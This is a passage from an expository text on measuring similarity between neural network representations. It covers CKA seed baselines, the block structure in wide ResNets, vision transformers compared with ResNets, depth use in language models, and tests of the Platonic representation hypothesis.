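Suppose that for some layer, linear CKA averages 0.80 between copies of architecture P, 0.60 between copies of Q, and 0.62 between P and Q. Next to P's baseline, 0.62 looks low, but Q's own copies are hardly more alike. Linear CKA is the cosine between two layers' scaled tables of dot products, so averaging it over independent seeds gives the same result as averaging the tables first. The two baselines are then the squared lengths of the average tables, and the cross-architecture score is their inner product. An inner product can't exceed the product of the lengths, so

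average CKA(P, Q) ≤ √(baseline of P × baseline of Q)

Here the ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.69, and the observed 0.62 is 89% of it. Most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 therefore comes from the random seed.

Ten copies of each architecture give 45 pairs within P, 45 within Q and 100 between them. These 190 scores come from only 20 networks, so a significance test should use the networks, not the pairs, as the sample.

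The analyst also needs a separate baseline for each layer. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of ResNets and pairs of VGG networks that differed only in their seed, then compared each pair using linear regression, Procrustes alignment and single-unit matching. All three scores fell with depth. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the unit-matching score ranged from 0.79 in the most similar layer to 0.23 in the least similar one. A score of 0.3 between two architectures could therefore indicate a large difference in an early layer, but no more than the effect of changing the seed in a late one.

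Architecture also affects which scores are suitable. Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations before matching units. This nearly always lowered the score in convolutional networks. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, the highest layer score fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The rotation made no difference in a vision transformer, so separately trained copies don't share preferred axes. This agrees with the fact that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated freely. Someone who compared the two architectures only by matching units could mistake an arbitrary rotation for a difference in what the networks represent.

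### Width and depth in image networks

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues used this design to compare wide and deep ResNets. One series had 32 to 164 layers at the standard width. The other had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times as many channels. They trained ten copies of each network for the CKA analysis. Both changes improved accuracy, but width helped more:

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
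|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, standard width | 93.5% | 71.2% |
| 164 layers, standard width | 94.4% | 73.9% |
| 14 layers, standard width | 92.0% | 67.8% |
| 14 layers, ten times as wide | 96.0% | 80.2% |

The activations of such large networks take too much memory to process at once. The group therefore computed the parts of the debiased CKA formula on batches of 256 images and averaged each part before dividing. With enough batches, this gives the same result as using the whole test set.

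In the smaller networks, the layer similarity matrix showed the usual checkerboard. As width or depth increased, a large square of high scores appeared, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Nguyen and colleagues call this square the block structure, which is different from a residual block. Its size and position varied between seeds. It also appeared in wide networks without residual connections, so those connections can't be its only cause.

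The block structure depended more on the network's size relative to its training data than on size alone. When the group trained the same architectures on fewer images, it appeared in narrower and shallower networks that hadn't shown it before.

#### One dominant component

Inside the block structure, the first principal component explained most of the variance in each layer, and it was nearly the same component throughout. Because CKA weights components by the product of their variances, one shared component can dominate the score. Suppose two layers share a component with 90% of the variance, and each spreads the remaining 10% evenly over ten components that the other layer lacks. Their CKA is

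0.9² / (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²) = 0.999

If the shared component had only half the variance, the score would still be 0.91. As a check, Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer. The block structure almost disappeared, while the matrices of smaller networks barely changed.

The layers inside the block structure still transformed their input nonlinearly. Their ReLU units switched between zero and positive values about as often as units elsewhere. But linear probes suggested that these layers contributed little to classification. Probe accuracy hardly improved across those layers, whereas it rose steadily with depth in networks without the block structure.

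The group then deleted residual blocks, working backwards from the end of each stage and leaving the residual connections in place. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with the block structure, but reduced it more in networks without it. The drop in accuracy also varied between seeds and appeared to depend on how large and distinct the block structure was.

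#### Across seeds and shapes

In a 38-layer network of standard width, which had no block structure, the similarity matrix comparing layers across two seeds closely resembled the one comparing layers within a single network. In larger networks, layers outside the block structure were somewhat similar across seeds, but layers inside it differed greatly.

The same pattern held between wide and deep networks with similar accuracy. Their layers matched at roughly the same relative depth when the block structure was absent, but when it was present, the layers inside the block matched nothing in the other network. The seed baseline is essential here because two copies of either network trained from different seeds differ in the same way. Without it, an analyst who compared one wide network with one deep one would find a large difference and might attribute it to their shapes.

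#### Differences in the errors

Nguyen and colleagues also applied a seed baseline to the networks' predictions. They compared 100 copies of a 62-layer ResNet with 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet twice as wide. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost identical, at 94.09% and 94.08%. For each image, they measured the share of copies that classified it correctly. These shares differed much more between the two architectures than between two groups of 100 copies with the same architecture. Wide and deep networks therefore make systematically different mistakes even when overall accuracy is equal.

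On ImageNet, the group started with ResNet-50 and made only its third stage either deeper or 2.8 times wider. Accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would produce about 50. The differences were small:

| Classes | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 68 kinds of structure or geological formation | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 62 kinds of consumer goods | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| 118 breeds of dog | 81.6% | 81.6% |

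Differences between classes accounted for only 11% of the variation in how the two architectures performed on individual images. The rest was variation among images of the same class. The study doesn't establish that any particular difference in the representations caused these errors.

### A few images behind the block structure

The 2020 results suggest that large networks contain redundant layers and that each network represents its inputs in its own way. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced both patterns to a small group of inputs.

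Most test images had small projections onto the first principal component of a layer inside the block structure, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with these extreme values looked alike and were the same images throughout the block structure. In one copy of a 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and in another, white ones. Excluding the 10% most extreme images from the analysis removed the block structure in all three copies tested, and excluding 1% was enough in one of them.

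Extending the earlier outlier example to two networks shows how a single outlier in each can produce the whole pattern. Two networks have two layers each, and each layer has one unit. In both networks, the first layer computes a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second computes b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The networks differ only in that network 1 adds 10 to both layers' activations for input 1, and network 2 does so for input 2. Linear CKA gives:

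| | Network 1, layer 1 | Network 1, layer 2 | Network 2, layer 1 | Network 2, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network 1, layer 1** | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Network 1, layer 2** | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Network 2, layer 1** | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Network 2, layer 2** | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Each network appears to have two redundant layers that the other network lacks. Without the outliers, the two layers within each network would instead have a CKA of 0, and matching layers in the two networks would have a CKA of 1.

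Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of background color by making solid-color images, each using the color of an original image's top-left pixel. Solid blue images strongly activated the network whose extreme images had blue backgrounds, but solid white images did not. The other network responded strongly to white but not to blue. The dominant component therefore reflects a real property of the photographs, though chance events in training affect which color dominates.

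The high scores inside the square therefore don't show that its layers treat ordinary images alike, and the low scores between seeds don't show that the networks treat them differently. The case that these layers are redundant depends on the probes and the deletions, which don't use CKA. An analyst comparing two such networks on ordinary images should exclude the extreme images of both, because the two networks usually have different ones.

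The block structure also depends on how the network was trained. Nguyen and colleagues eliminated it without reducing accuracy by adding a penalty whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, did the same. Randomly altering the colors of the training images reduced the structure, as did pretraining the network on other data. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining also made separately trained copies more similar. The seed baseline therefore depends on both the architecture and the training procedure, so a finding that wider networks are less consistent across seeds may not hold under a different procedure.

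In a 110-layer network, the square was partly visible after the first of 300 passes through the training data and looked much the same from about the 20th. However, the images that dominated it kept changing until much later. Comparing each checkpoint with the final network showed that the representation was still changing after the square's appearance had settled, which a matrix computed within each checkpoint would miss.

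### Convolution and attention

Changing from convolution to attention alters a network more than making it wider or deeper does. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring positions in an image. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token and uses attention to combine information from patches any distance apart. Many ViTs also have a class token, an extra vector that collects information for predicting the label.

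*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs with ResNets, mainly using models trained on JFT-300M, a very large Google collection of labelled photographs. The similarity matrices comparing layers within each ResNet showed distinct stages, with low scores between early and late layers. The ViTs' matrices were much more uniform, and even their early and late layers were similar.

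The cross-network matrices showed that the ViTs reached comparable representations in fewer layers:

| ResNet layers | Most similar ViT layers |
|---|---|
| Lower half | About the lowest quarter |
| Upper half | About the next third |
| No close match | The highest layers |

The lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 resembled about the lowest 25 layers of ViT-B/32, counting normalization and other intermediate steps as layers. Pairing the networks' layers by relative depth would therefore have compared the wrong ones.

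Attention to distant patches explains part of the difference. For each attention head (one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel), Raghu and colleagues measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it drew information from. Even the lowest ViT layers had both local and long-distance heads. They then used CKA to compare the lower ResNet layers with different subsets of heads from the first ViT block. Similarity to the ResNet layers fell steadily as the heads' average distance increased.

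#### The role of skip connections

Residual connections, also called skip connections, explain the uniform matrices. At each one, the group divided the length of the vector that bypassed the layers by the length of the update the layers added. This ratio was higher throughout the ViT than in ResNet-50, so each update changed the ViT's representation relatively little. In the first half of the ViT, the class token passed mainly through the skip connections, while the patches received relatively large updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

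To test the explanation, Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block were then very different from the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block also reduced accuracy by 4%. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with ResNets because it changes only one part of the architecture. As with network R in an earlier section, uniform scores don't mean that most of a ViT's layers are unnecessary.

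#### Readout and training data

Some apparent effects of attention come from other design choices. In the final layer of a standard ViT, each patch's token still closely resembled the corresponding part of the input image. This link to location was much weaker in a ResNet. But a ResNet averages over all positions before it predicts the label, whereas a standard ViT uses the class token. The link to location was also weaker in a ViT trained to average over its patches, so part of the difference came from how the network produces its answer.

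The effect of replacing convolution with attention also depends on the amount of training data. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers and were less accurate. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on only 3% of JFT-300M, the lower layers were already very similar to those of a ViT trained on all of it. The higher layers needed much more data to become similar, especially in the larger model. Linear probes on the middle layers of large ViTs were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the ViTs had been trained on JFT-300M rather than ImageNet.

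#### Later evidence

Later studies support parts of this account. Kapoor and colleagues found that layers of separately trained ViTs corresponded in order, as they do in convolutional networks, but that similarity between these models fell with depth. Some of the mismatch between the highest ViT layers and all ResNet layers may therefore reflect ordinary differences between training seeds.

The matrix may not be uniform for every ViT. The small transformer that Kapil and Upla studied had a boundary between its early and later layers. The 2022 work on dominant images also raises the possibility that a few inputs or components inflate the scores within a ViT. The skip-connection experiment doesn't rule this out, because those connections would also carry a dominant component forward. Repeating the analysis without the inputs with the largest activations would test this.

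### Depth in language models

Larger language models usually have more layers. The added layers might perform new computations on the results of earlier layers, or they might do the same work in smaller steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for evidence of either in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models.

They began with a sequential analysis, using ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K for most measurements. Let u_ℓ be the update that layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. The group skipped an earlier layer, recorded the changed update u′_ℓ and measured its relative change:

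‖u_ℓ − u′_ℓ‖ / ‖u_ℓ‖

A large value means that layer ℓ relies on the skipped layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, several measurements changed near the middle of the network:

| Measurement | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Size of updates relative to the stream | Fairly steady | Much smaller, except in the last few layers |
| Direction of updates | After the first layers, mostly against the stream, which erases features | Mostly along the stream, which strengthens features |
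| Effect of skipping a layer on later layers | Large | Small |
| Effect of skipping a layer on current predictions | Large | Large |
| Effect of skipping a layer on predictions for later tokens | Large | Small |

The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the final prediction near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. Removing one of these layers changes the current prediction, but later layers and later tokens seem to make little use of its results.

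#### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

A model that merely stretches out a computation should have layers that correspond to those of a shallower model. If its extra layers do something new, their activations should be hard to predict from any layer of the shallower model. To test this, Csordás and colleagues used two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f from the small model's activations to the large model's and measured the relative error:

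‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

Comparing a 28-layer model with a 48-layer model requires 1,344 maps, one for each pair of layers. Prediction errors were smallest between layers at the same relative depth. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

The diagonal is good evidence that the two models develop their representations in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the deeper model computes nothing new, because the error depends mainly on the largest parts of the activations. In network R from the earlier section, the final stream is (3a, 2b, c/2), and only the small third coordinate determines the output. A map from a network that computed a and b but not c would predict the first two coordinates perfectly and miss the third, yet its relative error would be only 0.5/√(9 + 4 + 0.25) = 0.14. Testing for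 new computation would require checking whether the part that the map fails to predict affects the deeper model's output.

Csordás and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The models differ in width as well as depth, so the result can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

#### Harder problems

If models use depth to build on intermediate results, harder problems should rely more on later layers. The group summarized this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_ℓ on later computation:

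d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps needed to answer a factual question. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

The arithmetic example from Gurnee and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a general claim that late layers only refine predictions. In Claude Opus 4.5, the intermediate results appeared in sequence in the later layers, and each affected the answer at the depth where it appeared. But the two studies used different models and methods, and a model could compute some results in sequence without using more layers for harder problems overall.

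Qwen 3 32B was an exception in the study because it used all its layers. Its early layers seemed to work independently until about layer 40, where the model began to combine information from earlier tokens. Across 132 published language models, deeper models also tended to perform better after controlling for width. Extra layers can therefore be worthwhile even if they only make the computation more precise.

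#### Follow-up studies

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tests whether the transition moves as models grow. It locates the transition in three ways: the layer where updates change from erasing features to strengthening them, the layer where the logit lens prediction's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final ones. The table gives the relative depth of each transition for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag.

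| Model | Layers | Updates change direction | Distance halves | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The relative depth of the transition is fairly stable when measured by the direction of updates, which supports the idea that larger models stretch out the same sequence. But the three measures differ on how much of the network comes after the transition, from 31% to 42% by the first measure to only 3% to 14% by the last. Some values are also unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the depth at which the distance halved was 0.75 on HellaSwag but 0.07 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability, and the logit lens can also be unreliable before the final layers.

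*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports similar stretching in a more controlled study. Transformers of different depths were trained on the same artificial data, for which an ideal algorithm needs a known number of steps. In the main experiments, the algorithm took seven steps and the transformers had eight layers. Deeper transformers showed the same trend in similarity, stretched over more layers. Differences in training data can't explain this result. However, once a network has enough layers for such a task, extra layers have nothing left to compute, while natural language may give them more to do.

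Training also affects whether models adapt their use of depth to a problem's difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examined GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. The evidence of adaptation was clearest in models whose fine-tuning didn't have to preserve their general language ability. These models reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier problems and used more layers to combine information on harder ones. Models that had to preserve their general language ability did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems, but they did begin combining information in earlier layers on harder ones.

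The design of the residual connections also matters. *DepthBench* (2026) describes experiments that made transformers narrower and deeper while keeping the number of parameters and the training budget roughly fixed. With the standard design, which normalizes each layer's input, extra depth helped little or even did harm. It consistently helped models with two alternative designs, though these required more computation. Hyper-connections maintain several parallel residual streams, and attention residuals use attention to weight the outputs of earlier layers instead of just adding them. Deleting or reordering layers had larger effects in these models, which suggests that their layers depended more on each other's results. The weak use of depth in Llama and Qwen may therefore come partly from their residual design and not from transformers in general.

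Csordás and colleagues had seen an early sign of this when they trained standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers repeatedly, on mathematics problems. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformers did, and it used more depth for later steps of a calculation than for earlier ones. But the standard transformers trained from scratch on these problems also used more depth for later steps. Most of the pretrained models did not, so the training data matter as well. The group examined only four problems by hand. *DepthBench* provides broader evidence because it varies the shape of the network systematically.

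Protein language models, like text models, use depth inefficiently. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that a subset of their layers does most of the useful computation and the others mainly refine the result. Which layers make up that subset varies with the type of model.

### Why public models are not enough

Published models are convenient to compare, but they rarely differ in only one respect. A Llama and a Gemma model differ in training data, tokenizer, length of training and many details of architecture. The experiments with JFT-300M show that changing the data alone can change a network's higher layers. Umar and Laio found that noise in the data can lower similarity even between networks with identical architectures.

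Models from one family are a better choice, but they still have limits. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, so comparing them holds depth constant, but the 1.5B and 14B models differ in both width and depth. Developers also usually release only one training run of each large model, so the analyst has no seed baseline.

The Pythia suite avoids some of these problems. Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, using copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds as a baseline. Pythia's developers trained both sizes mainly on the same text. The models still differ in both width and depth, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

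Similarities between public models are easier to interpret than differences. When Wolfram and Schein found matching sequences of layers in 24 language models, the variety among those models strengthened the result, because the match evidently didn't require identical data or architectures. If two of the models had not matched, any difference between them could have been the cause.

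## Whether networks converge as they grow

Some researchers have compared networks and argue that they become more alike as they become more capable, even when one was trained only on images and the other only on text. Whether the evidence supports this depends on the similarity score and on which layers the analyst compares.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks with different architectures, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to the training data. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it both derive from the same dog, so a network that learns enough from either should end up representing the same world.

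The group gives three reasons to expect networks to converge as they grow. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a single task, so training on many tasks narrows the choice. If a best representation exists, larger networks can get closer to it. Training also favours simple solutions, and the group suggests that this preference grows with network size.

They also derive the result for an idealized world of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two events occur close together. Networks that learn to tell such pairs from random ones end up with dot products equal, up to a constant, to

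K(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose "dog" and "ball" each make up 10% of events and together form 3% of nearby pairs. Then K = ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one word, the images occur together as often as the words do, so K is the same for both. An image network and a text network would then have the same table of dot products.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them. Huh and colleagues therefore varied the length of the captions and found that language models matched vision models more closely when the captions were more detailed.

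### The evidence from 2024

The group first compared 78 vision models using neighbour overlap with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 image-classification tasks had more similar representations. But the models included 17 vision transformers and 61 ResNets, some trained on synthetic images, so the more and less competent groups may also have differed in architecture and data.

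Comparing a vision model with a language model requires activation matrices whose rows correspond. The group used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, so that row i held the activations for an image in one matrix and for its caption in the other. They represented each image by its class token and each caption by the average over its tokens. They then computed neighbour overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

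Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was highest with CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions. But the best score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to perfect agreement is noise or a real difference.

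*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares alignment scores with those of other pairs of models, which is a better reference point than the theoretical maximum of 1. It reports that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models trained to match images with text, but much less than two models trained on the same kind of data. It also finds that the trend continues in newer language models, provided the captions are clean and informative.

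### How size can raise a score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić object that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, and they identify two causes.

The first is width, which inflates ordinary CKA when there are few inputs, as an earlier section explained. This also happens to layers that do have something in common. Suppose each unit in one layer has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other and is otherwise independent. The true CKA is 0.25, but with m inputs and n units per layer, the ordinary formula gives roughly

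(0.25m + n) / (m + n)

For 1,024 inputs, this is 0.40 with 256 units and 0.85 with 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true similarity. The models in the image–caption comparison had layers up to eight times as wide as the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

The second cause is layer selection. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer network have 1,920. The more pairs the analyst searches, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. The effect is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still raises the best score more for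 deeper networks. It affects any score, including neighbour overlap.

### Calibration by shuffling

The remedy extends the shuffling described in an earlier section to the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. For a vision model and a language model, the steps are:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one. Use the same shuffled order in every layer of the language model.
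3. Recompute all the scores and again keep only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort all the highest scores, including T, and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of them lie. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Compute the calibrated score, max((T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

The calibrated score is 0 if T doesn't exceed the threshold, and 1 for a perfect match. The share of the sorted scores that are at least as high as T, counting T itself, gives a p-value. The invented scores below show how calibration can remove a trend:

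| Models compared | Highest CKA, T | Threshold, τ | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and shallow | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Large and deep | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Step 3 is essential because the shuffled scores have to go through the same selection as the real score. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still favoured deeper networks.

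The method assumes that any caption could equally well have belonged to any image. If the data contain groups, such as several pictures of one building, the analyst should shuffle in a way that preserves the groups. Calibration removes only chance agreement, so it can't show whether the remaining similarity comes from training or from the architecture and the inputs, as it did between the untrained language models in an earlier section.

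### Which trends survive

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–caption comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each score, they measured the correlation between a language model's rank in predicting text and its similarity to the vision models.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
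| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row uses only 48 of the pairs. The first four scores are global because they depend on the distances or dot products between all inputs, and their trends mostly disappear. Debiased CKA already corrects for width but still had a correlation of 0.65, which suggests that layer selection also contributed to the original trend. Neighbour overlap is local, and almost all of its trend remains.

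All 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance would predict, even on global scores. The lost trend is evidence only against this similarity increasing with capability.

The result also undermines the 2024 evidence less than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same kind of data, and chose neighbour overlap partly for that reason. But the result does weaken the link between their evidence and their theory, because the idealized derivation predicts matching dot products for all pairs of events, near or far, which is what CKA tests.

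Gröger and colleagues also tested CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, and found no agreement after calibration. Models' representations are therefore becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. Comparisons of video models with language models showed the same pattern, although the trend towards shared neighbours was clear only for the larger video models.

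#### How local is local?

An input's ten nearest neighbours are usually much closer to it in a sample of a million than in a sample of 1,024. Ten is about 1% of 1,024, so neighbours in the smaller sample may have little in common beyond a broad subject, while agreeing on neighbours in the larger one requires finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the Wikipedia sample from 1,024 to a million pairs while keeping the number of neighbours fixed, and found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker. The chance level of neighbour overlap is tiny in both samples, so it can't explain the change. The surviving local trend may therefore reflect growing agreement about broad subjects more than about fine detail.

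Changing the training task may also increase agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations of text instead of the next token. It reports that this model agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times larger did. If this holds up, a trend across next-token predictors of different sizes reflects their shared training task as well as their size.

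### Neighbours, links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA is global and uses numerical values, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, which depends on the order of the distances and not their size. Either difference could explain why the trend disappears in CKA.

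To separate these explanations, the group added a global score that ignores the size of distances. It builds on the topological method described earlier, in which inputs join into larger pieces as a distance threshold rises. Each merge comes from a link between two inputs, and together these links form a minimum spanning tree, which connects all m inputs with m − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. Like neighbour overlap, it depends only on the order of the distances but does not compare the full ranking.

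They then made both scores sensitive to distance. After rescaling each network's distances, they gave a shared neighbour or link the weight

w = exp(−|ln D_X − ln D_Y| / t)

where D_X and D_Y are its distances in the two networks, and a smaller t demands closer agreement. The three settings highlighted in the paper treat mismatches very differently:

| Mismatch in distance | t = 1 | t = 0.01 | t = 0.0001 |
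|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After calibration, both scores generally rose with model capacity when distances didn't count. As t fell, agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both scores. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on numerical distances. A comparison of video with text showed the same pattern.

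The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because some of the rise in the global score could come from the local agreement already known. The link between an input and its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. The strictest setting isn't very informative, since two separately trained networks would hardly ever agree on a distance to within a hundredth of a percent. The trend already weakens under milder requirements, which is more useful evidence.

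### Close and distant sentences in language models

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models with each other, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. They averaged each sentence's token vectors at the penultimate layer and measured agreement with RSA, which correlates two models' tables of dissimilarities between sentences.

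To compare local and global agreement on one scale, they ranked the dissimilarities of all pairs of sentences in each model. They then correlated the ranks for only those pairs in which one sentence was among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model. As k grows, this becomes ordinary RSA over all pairs. On two samples of 10,000 sentences from the web, the average results were:

| Neighbours per sentence | Agreement |
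|---|---|
| 50 | About 0.10 |
| 2,000 | About 0.31 |
| All | About 0.53 |

The models agree fairly well on the broad arrangement of sentences but much less on the order of distances among close ones. Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that agreement can also fall as neighbourhoods widen, so the method doesn't always produce a rising curve.

The method's way of selecting pairs can lower the score for small neighbourhoods. If two models are unrelated, a pair chosen because it is close in one will usually be at an ordinary distance in the other, which creates a negative correlation. If every chosen pair ranked at the very bottom in one model and anywhere in the other, the correlation would be −0.6. A score of 0.10 may therefore represent more agreement than it appears to, and the gap between it and 0.53 may overstate the difference between local and global agreement. Shuffling the sentences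 of one model would show what score unrelated models get at each neighbourhood size.

#### Sentences with something in common

Closeness in a model is only one way to define a neighbourhood. Wu and Khosla also used another language model to generate sentences that share a chosen property. For each property, they had 150 varied anchor sentences and 50 related sentences per anchor. RSA across the anchors averaged 0.48. Within the groups of related sentences it was:

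| What the sentences share | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Context | 0.46 |
| Pattern of relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Syntactic form | 0.33 |

Agreement is clearly lower only when the sentences all have the same syntactic form, with the same kind of clause and word order but different content. This may be because some of the agreement on the varied anchors comes from models all separating sentences by form, which they can't do when every sentence has the same form.

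Further tests suggest that agreement between language models doesn't always reflect a shared understanding of the text. The researchers compared one model's dissimilarities among the original sentences with another's dissimilarities between original and altered sentences. Changes in negation, such as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping the two people in sentences like "The president advised the doctor" hardly affected agreement, so agreement on such sentences probably rests largely on their words. When both models received lists of invented words, agreement was still 0.31, which a shared model of reality can't explain because the lists describe nothing.

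### A level of agreement is not a trend

Wu and Khosla found stronger agreement globally than locally, while Gröger and colleagues found that only local agreement grows with capability. These results are compatible because the first concerns the level of agreement between models and the second concerns how agreement changes as models improve. The invented scores below satisfy both:

| Models compared | Close sentences | All sentences |
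|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Two stronger models | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Global agreement is higher than local agreement in both rows, but only local agreement rises from the first row to the second. Averaging the rows gives 0.10 for local agreement and 0.53 for global agreement, the levels that Wu and Khosla observed. These averages do not show how agreement changes with capability, and neither do Wu and Khosla's scores of 0.33 for sentences of one syntactic form and 0.48 for the anchors. Finding out whether language models converge would require computing the scores separately for weaker and stronger models.

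The studies also measured different things. Gröger and colleagues compared vision with language and counted shared neighbours, while Wu and Khosla compared language models and used the order of the distances among close sentences. An input can have the same ten neighbours in two models, but in a different order. Low agreement on that order fits the finding that local distances differ between models.

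Neither objection about size applies strongly to Wu and Khosla's global result. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance level of RSA stayed near zero at every width. Wu and Khosla also used one fixed layer per model, which leaves no room for layer selection.

### What one layer leaves out

Comparing models at a fixed layer near the end shows only how they arrange sentences shortly before their output. Two models could reach similar arrangements through different intermediate steps, or go through the same steps and differ only near the end, where the layers prepare for each model's training task. BERT fills in missing words, while Llama predicts the next one, so a low score between their penultimate layers doesn't rule out closer agreement in the middle. Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers avoids missing such a match, but it doesn't show that the models process sentences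 in the same way, because one similar pair of layers is enough to produce a high score.

Wu and Khosla repeated their linguistic tests at different relative depths. Agreement measured by RSA fell overall with depth within every type of sentence group. Sentences of one syntactic form had the lowest agreement at every depth, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of layer.

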